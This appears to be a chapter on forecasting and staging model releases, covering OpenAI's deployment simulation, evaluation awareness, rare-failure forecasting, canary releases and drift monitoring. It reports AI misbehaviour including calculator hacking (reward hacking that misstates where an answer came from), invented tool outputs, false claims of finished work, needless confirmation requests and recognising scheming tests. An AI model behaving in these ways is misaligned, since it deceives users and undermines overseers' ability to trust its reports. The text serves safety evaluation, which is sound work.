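When a team replaces a model because a new one scored higher in offline evaluation, it is predicting that the new one will also do better in use. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, examined such predictions at Booking.com, a travel site with about 150 models in production. The company measured the models' value in A/B tests and found that a model with a higher offline score did not necessarily bring in more business.

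In 23 comparisons between an established model and a new one, the correlation between the gain in offline score and the business gain was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. The interval excludes a strong positive correlation but not a weak one. These figures come from Motohashi's (2019) slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*.

Bernardi and colleagues give four reasons why a gain in offline tests may not produce a business gain. The old model may already have captured nearly all the value available. The new model may raise a proxy, such as clicks, without raising bookings. Its predictions may be accurate enough to unsettle people. It may also give most users the same results as the old one. Suppose the two models agree for 95% of users, and the new one raises bookings by 2% among the rest. Total bookings then rise by only 0.1%, which a company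 could detect only with a very large A/B test.

Offline accuracy scores also leave out the effect of a model's speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model has to increase bookings enough to offset the loss from the delay.

Booking.com still used offline evaluation as a health check. A model that failed the check would normally not have reached an A/B test, so the 23 comparisons can't show how well offline scores identify bad models. Offline scores did much better in a later study at Amazon, *How Well Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models*, which compared 36 offline measures with live tests. The best measure agreed with the live result on which of two models was better 97% of the time, though that figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of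 36. The study also tested only whether offline scores could predict which model was better, which is easier than predicting how much business a model will bring in.

### How often proposed changes help

Most changes that web companies test are not machine-learning models, but the results show how well experienced teams judge their own ideas. Bing (2013) reports that fewer than a third of ideas at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, and that the share was lower at its search engine. Slides by Dmitriev (2016), of Microsoft's experimentation team, report that about a third of the company's ideas made things significantly better, about a third made things significantly worse, and about a third made no significant difference.

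Success rates elsewhere seem to be no higher. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, from a company that sells testing software, lists rates of 15% for Bing and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, all from older publications. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a more recent talk about Booking.com, gives a success rate of under 25% across 150,000 experiments.

These rates don't prove that the teams were overconfident. Teams build features because they believe in them, as Dmitriev notes, but rarely state how likely they think success is. Trying an idea with a 10% chance of success is sensible if the test takes little effort and one success gains much more than ten failures lose. Large web companies can tolerate many failures because each runs thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of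 Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on A/B tests. But if Microsoft had released its ideas without testing them, about a third would have made things worse.

A low success rate also makes good test results less trustworthy. Let π be the share of changes that truly help. Suppose an A/B test detects 80% of those, and wrongly shows a significant improvement for 2.5% of the others. The share of apparent successes that are false is then

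0.025(1 − π) / [0.025(1 − π) + 0.8π]

About 6% of apparent successes are false if a third of changes help, and 22% are false if only 10% help. The same base-rate arithmetic applies to Epic's sepsis alerts.

### How OpenAI simulates a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to forecast the behaviour of a language model. Deployment simulation replays recent real conversations with an unreleased model, in five steps:

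1. From conversations with the current model, OpenAI draws a random sample of messages from users. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. OpenAI fixes a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs in the replies. That rate is the forecast.
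5. After release, OpenAI applies the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer and were released between August 2025 and March 2026. It used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine covered behaviour such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI used another of its models to grade the replies.

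### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI already had a set of "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These covered nine of the 20 categories, which gave 27 cases across the three model changes. In 13 of the 27, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

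The difference is only limited evidence that the simulation predicts better. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and OpenAI worked out the other nine predictions after the models were already in use. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong were ties, in which neither model produced any extremist content, so the test predicted neither an increase nor a decrease. The two methods differed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. If each method had been equally likely to be right in such a case, one or the other would have been right in all five about 6% of the time.

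A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine times. The simulation's record when it forecasts a large change is more useful to a developer. By the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and ten of those 12 rates moved in the forecast direction.

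### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in accuracy. The table gives some of the best and worst, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
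| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's main test compared these forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. For each category, it scored a forecast rate p against the K cases found in N replies:

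score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising under the forecast. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation scored better than a forecast of no change, but its average score was slightly worse, so it showed no overall gain (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

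The simulation would have been more accurate than the no-change assumption overall without its large errors in two categories, made-up facts and calculator hacking, but a developer preparing a release cannot know which forecasts to ignore. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It was closer than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

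Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and measured rates across all three changes of model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change can correlate strongly with the measured rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

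OpenAI publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, OpenAI improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The table shows the new forecasts. The first forecasts did not clearly beat either the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The final analysis favours the simulation over the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but it includes a correction made after the team had seen the results, so Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation.

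All five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low. A developer who trusted them would have expected a better-behaved model than users got. These errors came from the measuring method, so they don't show that OpenAI's staff were too optimistic. The forecasts were single numbers without ranges, so nobody can check whether the company had the right level of confidence in them.

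### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. For example, if a user asks what 37 tickets at £18.50 cost, the model might type the calculation into the browser and present the answer as something it had looked up. The total may well be correct, but the model has misled the user about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted.

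The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. This is encouraging, but they already knew about the fault when they ran the audit, and the fault was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations from after the release. Writing r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its rate in production, the error splits into two parts:

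r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first part comes from using old conversations, which may differ from the ones people have with the new model. The second comes from differences between the simulation and the real product, and it caused most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

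OpenAI had run the simulation through different software from what serves users, and suspects that this was the main cause. With several of the faults in Anthropic's Claude, too, the tested system differed from the one in use. OpenAI says it has since corrected the difference in software, but the paper contains no later forecast for ChatGPT to show how much this helped.

### What the simulation leaves out

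Simulated deployment can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

The simulation also left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product, other companies' software, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It simulated only one reply at a time, so it could miss problems that develop over a long exchange, although early trials with several replies didn't improve the forecasts. The 20 categories didn't include a general measure of sycophancy. OpenAI would have had to rely on the audit or on narrower categories, such as emotional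 reliance, to catch the sycophancy in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. For GPT-5.4, it underestimated the rate of emotional reliance threefold.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, another language model therefore simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. When a detector model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a simpler simulation gave 11.6%. The researchers had adjusted the simulation to make real and simulated sessions harder for that detector to tell apart, and they did not report whether the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.5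 were correct.

OpenAI checked its own forecasts, using categories it chose, graders it built and conversations only it could access. Using the same grader before and after release tests whether the two counts agree, but not whether either is accurate. If the grader missed half of all lies both times, the forecast could still match the later count exactly. In the company's favour, it registered its hypotheses in advance and disclosed an error in its data whose correction weakened its main result.

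Outsiders can make rougher forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside group could use this method to check for large changes, but it would need the company's data to confirm the result.

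### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, which cast doubt on GPT-6.2 Astra's test scores, can also distort forecasts. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For six groups of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

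These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would notice one without being asked. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They found such statements in 26.8% of transcripts from tests of scheming (secretly working against its developer's wishes), 1.2% of transcripts from tests of reward hacking, 0.018% of real conversations and no transcripts from the four groups of ability tests. Most of the 26.8% came from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. In the other scheming tests, the rate ranged from 0 to 14%. A model given a task about evaluation may also write about evaluations without recognising that it is being tested.

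A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.9% of transcripts from a mathematics competition as tests, but had no obvious reason to answer those questions differently in real use. In separate runs, GPT-5.2 read the reasoning from each task and rated, from 0 to 4, how strongly awareness of being tested had influenced the decisions. The average was 1.1 for the scheming tests and almost zero for real conversations. These ratings suggest an effect in some safety tests, but they depend on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model decided. Comparing what the model does on the same task with and without the signs of a test would provide stronger evidence.

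Deployment simulation replays real conversations, which avoids most of the signs that a model is being tested. This is a good reason to use it even if its forecasts of exact rates are poor. But a model can also misbehave more in production for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, although simulated and real conversations had looked almost equally test-like to GPT-5.2.

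### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer who sees no failure in 1,000 trials can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% (the rule of three). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of queries. They measure the chance, p, that a query leads to a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did, either by asking the same question many times or by calculating the chance of a particular answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

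They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger collection. Each query gets a score that rises with p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the most dangerous queries, the theory suggests that the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ, should fall along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n. Solving for p gives

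−log pₙ = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that come from the fitted line. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the chance p of a harmful answer is one in a million for a query at the top 1% mark and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1% mark. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would have about a 1.7% chance (10^(−1.78)) of producing a harmful answer. Someone who sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one, although asking each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced none.

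Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's 2024 models. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then made forecasts from small samples and checked them against much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, which included samples as small as 100, the figure was 72%.

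A tenfold error can be tolerable when the question is whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. The extreme-value method's average error was much larger, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For safety, overestimating the risk is usually the better mistake, although it could delay a harmless release.

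Estimating a very small probability by asking a question repeatedly takes a very large number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then weights each answer to correct for how much more likely the steering made it. If the original model gives a certain answer once in a million tries and the steered copy gives it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. The developer can then estimate a one-in-a-million risk from far fewer answers.

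Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples, not against a real release. The larger samples were at most about a thousand times the size of the smaller ones. Both came from the same source, so the experiments involved no distribution shift. Real users find new uses for a model, and people who want harmful answers change their questions when the first ones fail. If people have started asking different things, ten scores from last month's queries can't be used to predict how dangerous next month's will be.

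## Staged release: shadow runs, small groups and rollback

Developers can forecast how a new version will behave, and they can also try it on live traffic before releasing it to everyone. They do this in stages, so that a fault the offline tests missed reaches few people, or none, before someone notices it.

### The stages in order

For systems where mistakes are dangerous, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on models that learn by trial and error, recommends starting with offline tests and simulations, then doing a shadow run, then a canary release. It recommends full release only after the developer has also tested the monitoring and the rollback. Makers of consumer products often add trials with staff and volunteers.

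In a shadow run, the developer records the new version's answers to copies of live requests without showing them to users. Because the inputs are real and new, the run can expose a difference between test and production data. It can also reveal that leakage inflated the test score, because an input that doesn't exist yet at prediction time will be missing. But it can't show how people respond to the answers. In a chat, the user's second message depends on the live version's first reply, so the copied conversation stops making sense after one turn. A shadow copy of an agent that books flights must not book any, so booking goes untested. Google adds that two versions can interfere with each other. If they share a store of recent results, for example, the new one will look faster than it is.

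Employees who use the new version can notice bad behaviour that no test measures, but they are few and know the product too well to be typical users. An opt-in trial gives the new version to volunteers, who can describe a problem in words instead of just rating an answer.

For a canary release, the developer chooses a small share of users or requests at random and compares them with a control group over the same hours. Comparing the service before and after a change is much less reliable, because Monday's users behave differently from Sunday's. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, advise comparing the canary with a freshly started copy of the old version, since servers that have run for days differ from new ones in ways unrelated to the version. They also suggest running the procedure with the same version on both sides, so that any alarm is known to be false.

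A canary release checks whether anything is broken. An A/B test is usually larger and longer, and is meant to show whether users are better off. After full release, the developer can keep a small group on the old version for some months. Comparing this group with everyone else can reveal slow harm, such as users who like the new version at first but gradually leave. The comparison can miss harm that spreads to both groups, as when a lending model favours applicants who wear Oxford shoes and every applicant starts wearing them.

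The table shows which of the five ways of being misled each stage can expose, provided that someone checks the results.

| Stage | Too few examples | Different data | Wrong measure | Reused or leaked data | Different system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Staff use | No | No | Partly | Partly | Only with the public version |
| Opt-in trial | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
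| Canary release | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| A/B test | Partly | Yes | Only if it measures something new | Yes | Yes |
| Group kept on old version | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Full release | Yes | Yes | Partly, through complaints | Yes | Yes |

An A/B test doesn't remove the problem of selection if a team tries many versions and keeps the winner.

Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, and if complaints stop afterwards, that is evidence that the new version caused them. Rolling back can be harder than reinstalling the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model depends on its input definitions and on search indexes, which may have changed along with it. The developer therefore has to record and restore the whole combination. One quick method is to keep the old version running on its own servers and redirect traffic to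 it, but this takes twice as many machines.

### How many uses a small release needs

Suppose people use a product a million times a day and a 1% canary handles 10,000 of those uses. A failure that affects one use in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

After three days the chance is 95%. But one failure among 30,000 uses is easy to overlook, and the old version may fail sometimes too.

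Finding out whether the new version fails more often takes far longer. To tell a rate of two in 10,000 from one in 10,000, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0002 + 0.0001) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 uses

or about 24 days of a 1% canary. If the developer compares the canary with all the other users instead of an equally small group, about 16 days are enough. That gives up the fresh copy of the old version that Davidovich and Chamley recommend. Both figures assume that uses are independent. If the fault hits the same few people again and again, the canary needs more time.

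A smaller canary doesn't reduce the harm from such a subtle fault. With groups of equal size, the new version has to handle about 235,000 uses to reveal the fault, whatever its share of traffic, and those uses will include about 24 extra failures. A 1% canary spreads those failures over 24 days, and a 10% canary over two and a half.

Small canaries limit the harm from severe faults while staff react. If a new version fails on one request in five and staff take an hour to withdraw it, a full release causes about 8,300 failures in that hour and a 1% canary about 83. But the developer has to track each version's error rate separately. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of requests and gets 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which staff could mistake for a routine problem.

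Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* advises watching errors and delays during a canary release and ignoring engagement and retention, because 1% of users is too small a sample. If 40% of users normally return the following week, comparing two groups of 10,000 would reliably detect a fall to 38%, but not to 39%. For a company with a hundred million users, 1% is a million people, which is enough to detect the smaller fall.

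### Stopping rules and repeated looks

A stopping rule sets out, before the trial starts, which measures count, how long the trial will last and what result will end it. Without one, a team can keep the trial running until a day with good results because it wants to release, or stop after the first bad day because it is nervous.

Checking the data repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer checks once. If they check ten times at evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance is about 19%, because a random difference has ten opportunities to cross the threshold.

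Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that engineers at Netflix, where they worked, checked test results repeatedly. To measure how this affected false alarms, they simulated 100 canary tests of two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard statistical test raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 simulations, and another in 57.

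Their remedy is a wider margin of error that holds at every moment of the trial. Suppose the developer records how long each video takes to start and estimates the share that start within any given time. For a single look at n observations, that estimate is accurate to within

ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − α. If the developer may look after every observation, the margin becomes

ε = 0.85 × √([ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n)

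where e is about 2.718. With 10,000 observations and α at 5%, the first margin is 1.4 points and the second is 2.8. Permission to look at any time therefore doubles the margin, and getting the same precision takes about four times as much data. In the simulations, the method raised no false alarms.

Lindon and colleagues' procedure also has a rule for letting a version through. The developer decides beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, and the trial ends once the data exclude anything larger. In one real canary test, the method took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect slower starts. Netflix's older method, which was designed for a single look at the data, would have taken half an hour or more.

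Rare errors can be compared more simply. If two groups are the same size and the versions are equally good, each error is as likely to come from one as from the other. The new version would then produce 16 or more of 20 errors only about 0.6% of the time. Busy hours don't distort the comparison, because they affect both groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops tests for such counts that a developer can check continuously.

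How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors software updates in Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. When Microsoft sent an urgent security fix to millions of machines, it set the system to miss as few faults as possible, because it had enough staff to investigate every alarm.

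### When the stages fail

A live trial that measures the wrong thing can support a bad release, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o did. Canary releases are especially prone to this because their measures are mostly technical, so a chatbot's false answer counts as a success if it arrives quickly.

Some harm appears too late for a short trial to catch. Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of an update, but one update to a network component made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours afterwards. Gandalf caught the fault because it compares faults with updates over 30 days as well as over the first hour. Harm to people can take much longer to appear, and a trial of a few weeks won't show whether a chatbot makes someone lonelier over a year.

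Early users may also be unusual, since volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and a canary at a quiet time of day won't reveal faults that appear only under heavy traffic. Even a long series of stages may not include the setting where a fault appears. One Azure update passed all the earlier stages but failed in a region in the south of France, where it exposed a bug in another component. Because the update was still spreading region by region, the failure affected only three customer subscriptions.

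Having staff use a release first is a poor test if they have a different version from customers. This was one reason Anthropic's staff missed the bug that deleted Claude Code's reasoning. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

People can overrule a correct warning. When Gandalf issued an alert to stop an update to an Azure service, the team responsible said from experience that its change hadn't caused the errors, and the release manager let the update continue. After Gandalf issued another alert at the next stage, the team investigated and found that its update was at fault. By then, customers in the trial regions had the faulty version, though the fault did not reach full production. False alarms make this kind of mistake more likely, because staff learn to distrust the system.

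Rollback restores software but does not undo actions the software has already taken, such as when OpenAI's long-running agent published a post. Google's method for calculating the risk of a canary release counts only failed requests and explicitly leaves out incidents such as a data leak. Even a 1% canary may be too large if it could cause that kind of harm.

### Evidence that staging catches faults

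The best published evidence comes from Gandalf, the system that monitors software updates as they roll out across Microsoft's Azure cloud. Over eight months in 2018, it caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. It kept 99.2% of the updates it flagged as suspicious from reaching full production. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and Li and colleagues report that no bad update caused a serious outage during those months.

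Li and colleagues also report figures for a second group, the services that manage the system. They say that Gandalf caught 99.8% of the faults in more than 1,200 regional updates, but by their own counts it caught 95%. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faults, so it caught 37 of 39. The 99.8% matches the share of all updates, good and bad, in which it didn't miss a fault.

Microsoft did not release a comparable set of updates without stages, so the study can't show how many outages staging prevented. Some of the faults might have been found just as quickly in a full release, but with more damage. Crashed machines are also much easier to detect than a model that has become slightly worse at diagnosis.

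Other companies give less detail. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley, who worked for Waze and Google. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, puts over 80% of its releases through a canary. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen credit its in-house system with significant improvements in reliability. Both accounts describe companies' own tools for releasing ordinary software.

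The evidence on staged release of machine-learning models is thin. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, an account of changes made in 2025, describes a platform with more than 400 active uses of machine learning. The company ran shadow tests for over 75% of its most important live uses, began each release with a small share of traffic, and rolled back automatically if errors, delays or processor load passed a limit. Uber says that regressions which once lasted for days are now detected within hours, but it doesn't report how many faults the stages caught or missed.

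Shadow runs can find faults that offline tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI-based components, using robots as the case study. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected regressions, and shadow runs found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case in which a component became unstable when it retried a failed step, because that fault appeared only under live timing. The experiment does not show how often real upgrades have faults that isolated tests miss.

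*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a shadow run of an automatic monitor for a language-model agent. In its offline test, the monitor had caught all six faults and raised no false alarms on four good cases. On its first day with live data, it mistook identically formatted star ratings from about ten sources for a sign of invented content. In real use, it would have raised that alarm every day. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That result is still compatible with false alarms on up to 11% of days. Because the monitor flagged no real faults in that time, the result also doesn't show whether it can catch them.

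### Releasing early in order to learn

Every stage that shows users the new version's answers exposes them to its faults, and people disagree about how soon that is justified. OpenAI argues that it can't predict every problem, and that real use helps it find subtle ones, such as changes in tone, and learn what matters to users. The GPT-4o update only partly supports this argument, because OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk, and an offline test for it could probably have found the fault too.

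Delay also has drawbacks, because bug fixes and security repairs reach users later and changes pile up. Google argues for frequent releases partly because each then contains fewer changes and is easier to reverse. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Fouad Matin, who works on cybersecurity at OpenAI, argues for wide access. He says every team needs to be able to secure its own systems, and nobody should be "picking winners and losers". Even so, the release he was describing began with vetted organisations.

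The opposing argument is that a company that learns from failures in use makes other people bear the risk. When Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, the children at risk had not agreed to take part in a test. In discussing GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez objected to relying on a company's voluntary process, and his objection applies here too.

The main worry about models that can find and exploit security flaws is irreversible harm. An attacker who uses such a model to break into a company keeps what they stole even if the developer later withdraws the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026, developers were so worried about their own models that they were reluctant to release them widely. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies.

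OpenAI has since restricted several releases. In June, at the US government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". In September OpenAI announced a general release of Astra but, according to Fortune (2026), reserved the model's most advanced security features for a handful of partners, to help defenders without helping attackers.

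On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, and it planned to extend access within weeks to all approved members of its programme for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's figures. The model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's maker has begun to fix. It also helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Restricting access keeps criminals from using the model to find such flaws, but it also prevents organisations without access from using it to check their own systems.

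These restricted releases control who can use a model, but they are less useful for finding its everyday faults. A few security specialists will ask different questions than the public would, so a trouble-free month with them is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a lonely teenager.

Medicine offers a possible compromise. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues to let medical models change after release, but under clinical trial rules and with continuous monitoring. For high-risk language-model features, the paper suggests starting with a shadow run, which puts no patient in danger. Trial rules normally require informed consent and outside oversight, which would answer much of the objection that people are exposed to risks they haven't accepted. Consent is harder to arrange for driverless cars and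 agents, because a volunteer can't accept the risk on behalf of a pedestrian or the owner of a website the agent visits.

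## Monitoring a model after release

After a new version has reached every user, its developer can still monitor the model's inputs and outputs, the outcome of each case, and user complaints.

| Signal | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Don't show whether the answers are right |
| Outputs | At once | Don't show whether the answers are right |
| True outcomes | Seconds to months later | Often late, and missing for some cases |
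| Complaints | Hours to weeks later | Cover only the faults that users notice |

The most useful signal of a model's performance is whether its predictions turn out to be right, but this is often the slowest to arrive. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a payment, and of a bad loan only months after lending the money. Engineers therefore often track changes in the model's inputs instead, but earlier research cited in the paper found that such changes are only weakly correlated with losses in performance.

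### Measuring drift in the inputs

A common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). The developer sorts the values of an input into groups and compares each group's share in the original data, pᵢ, with its share in production, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares match. By custom, a value above 0.25 is a reason for alarm.

Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will renew. When it tested its model, 90% of subscribers were regular listeners and 10% were occasional ones. Now each group makes up half. The index is

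(0.5 − 0.9) × ln(0.5/0.9) + (0.5 − 0.1) × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88

which is more than three times the alarm level. The damage may still be small. If the model predicts that all regular listeners will renew and all occasional ones will leave, and is right about 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, its accuracy falls from 93.5% to 87.5%.

Now suppose the mix stays at 90/10 but a cheaper rival opens, and only 70% of regular listeners renew. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 80 = 71%. The index stays at zero because the inputs haven't changed. The model's outputs haven't changed either, so only data on who actually renewed can reveal this concept shift.

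A fixed alarm level also doesn't account for sample size. When two samples of 100 cases are each divided into ten groups, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. Statistical tests do account for sample size, but with enough data they detect differences too small to matter.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs altered in ten ways, for example by adding noise or removing some images of one class. The table gives the share of these shifts that three of the methods detected, by the number of new images available.

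| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the existing classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Whether a new model could tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall used the confidence that the classifier already assigns to each class, so a developer can apply it without building anything new. Small shifts were much harder to detect than large ones. With 1,000 images, this method detected 40% of the small shifts and 96% of the large ones.

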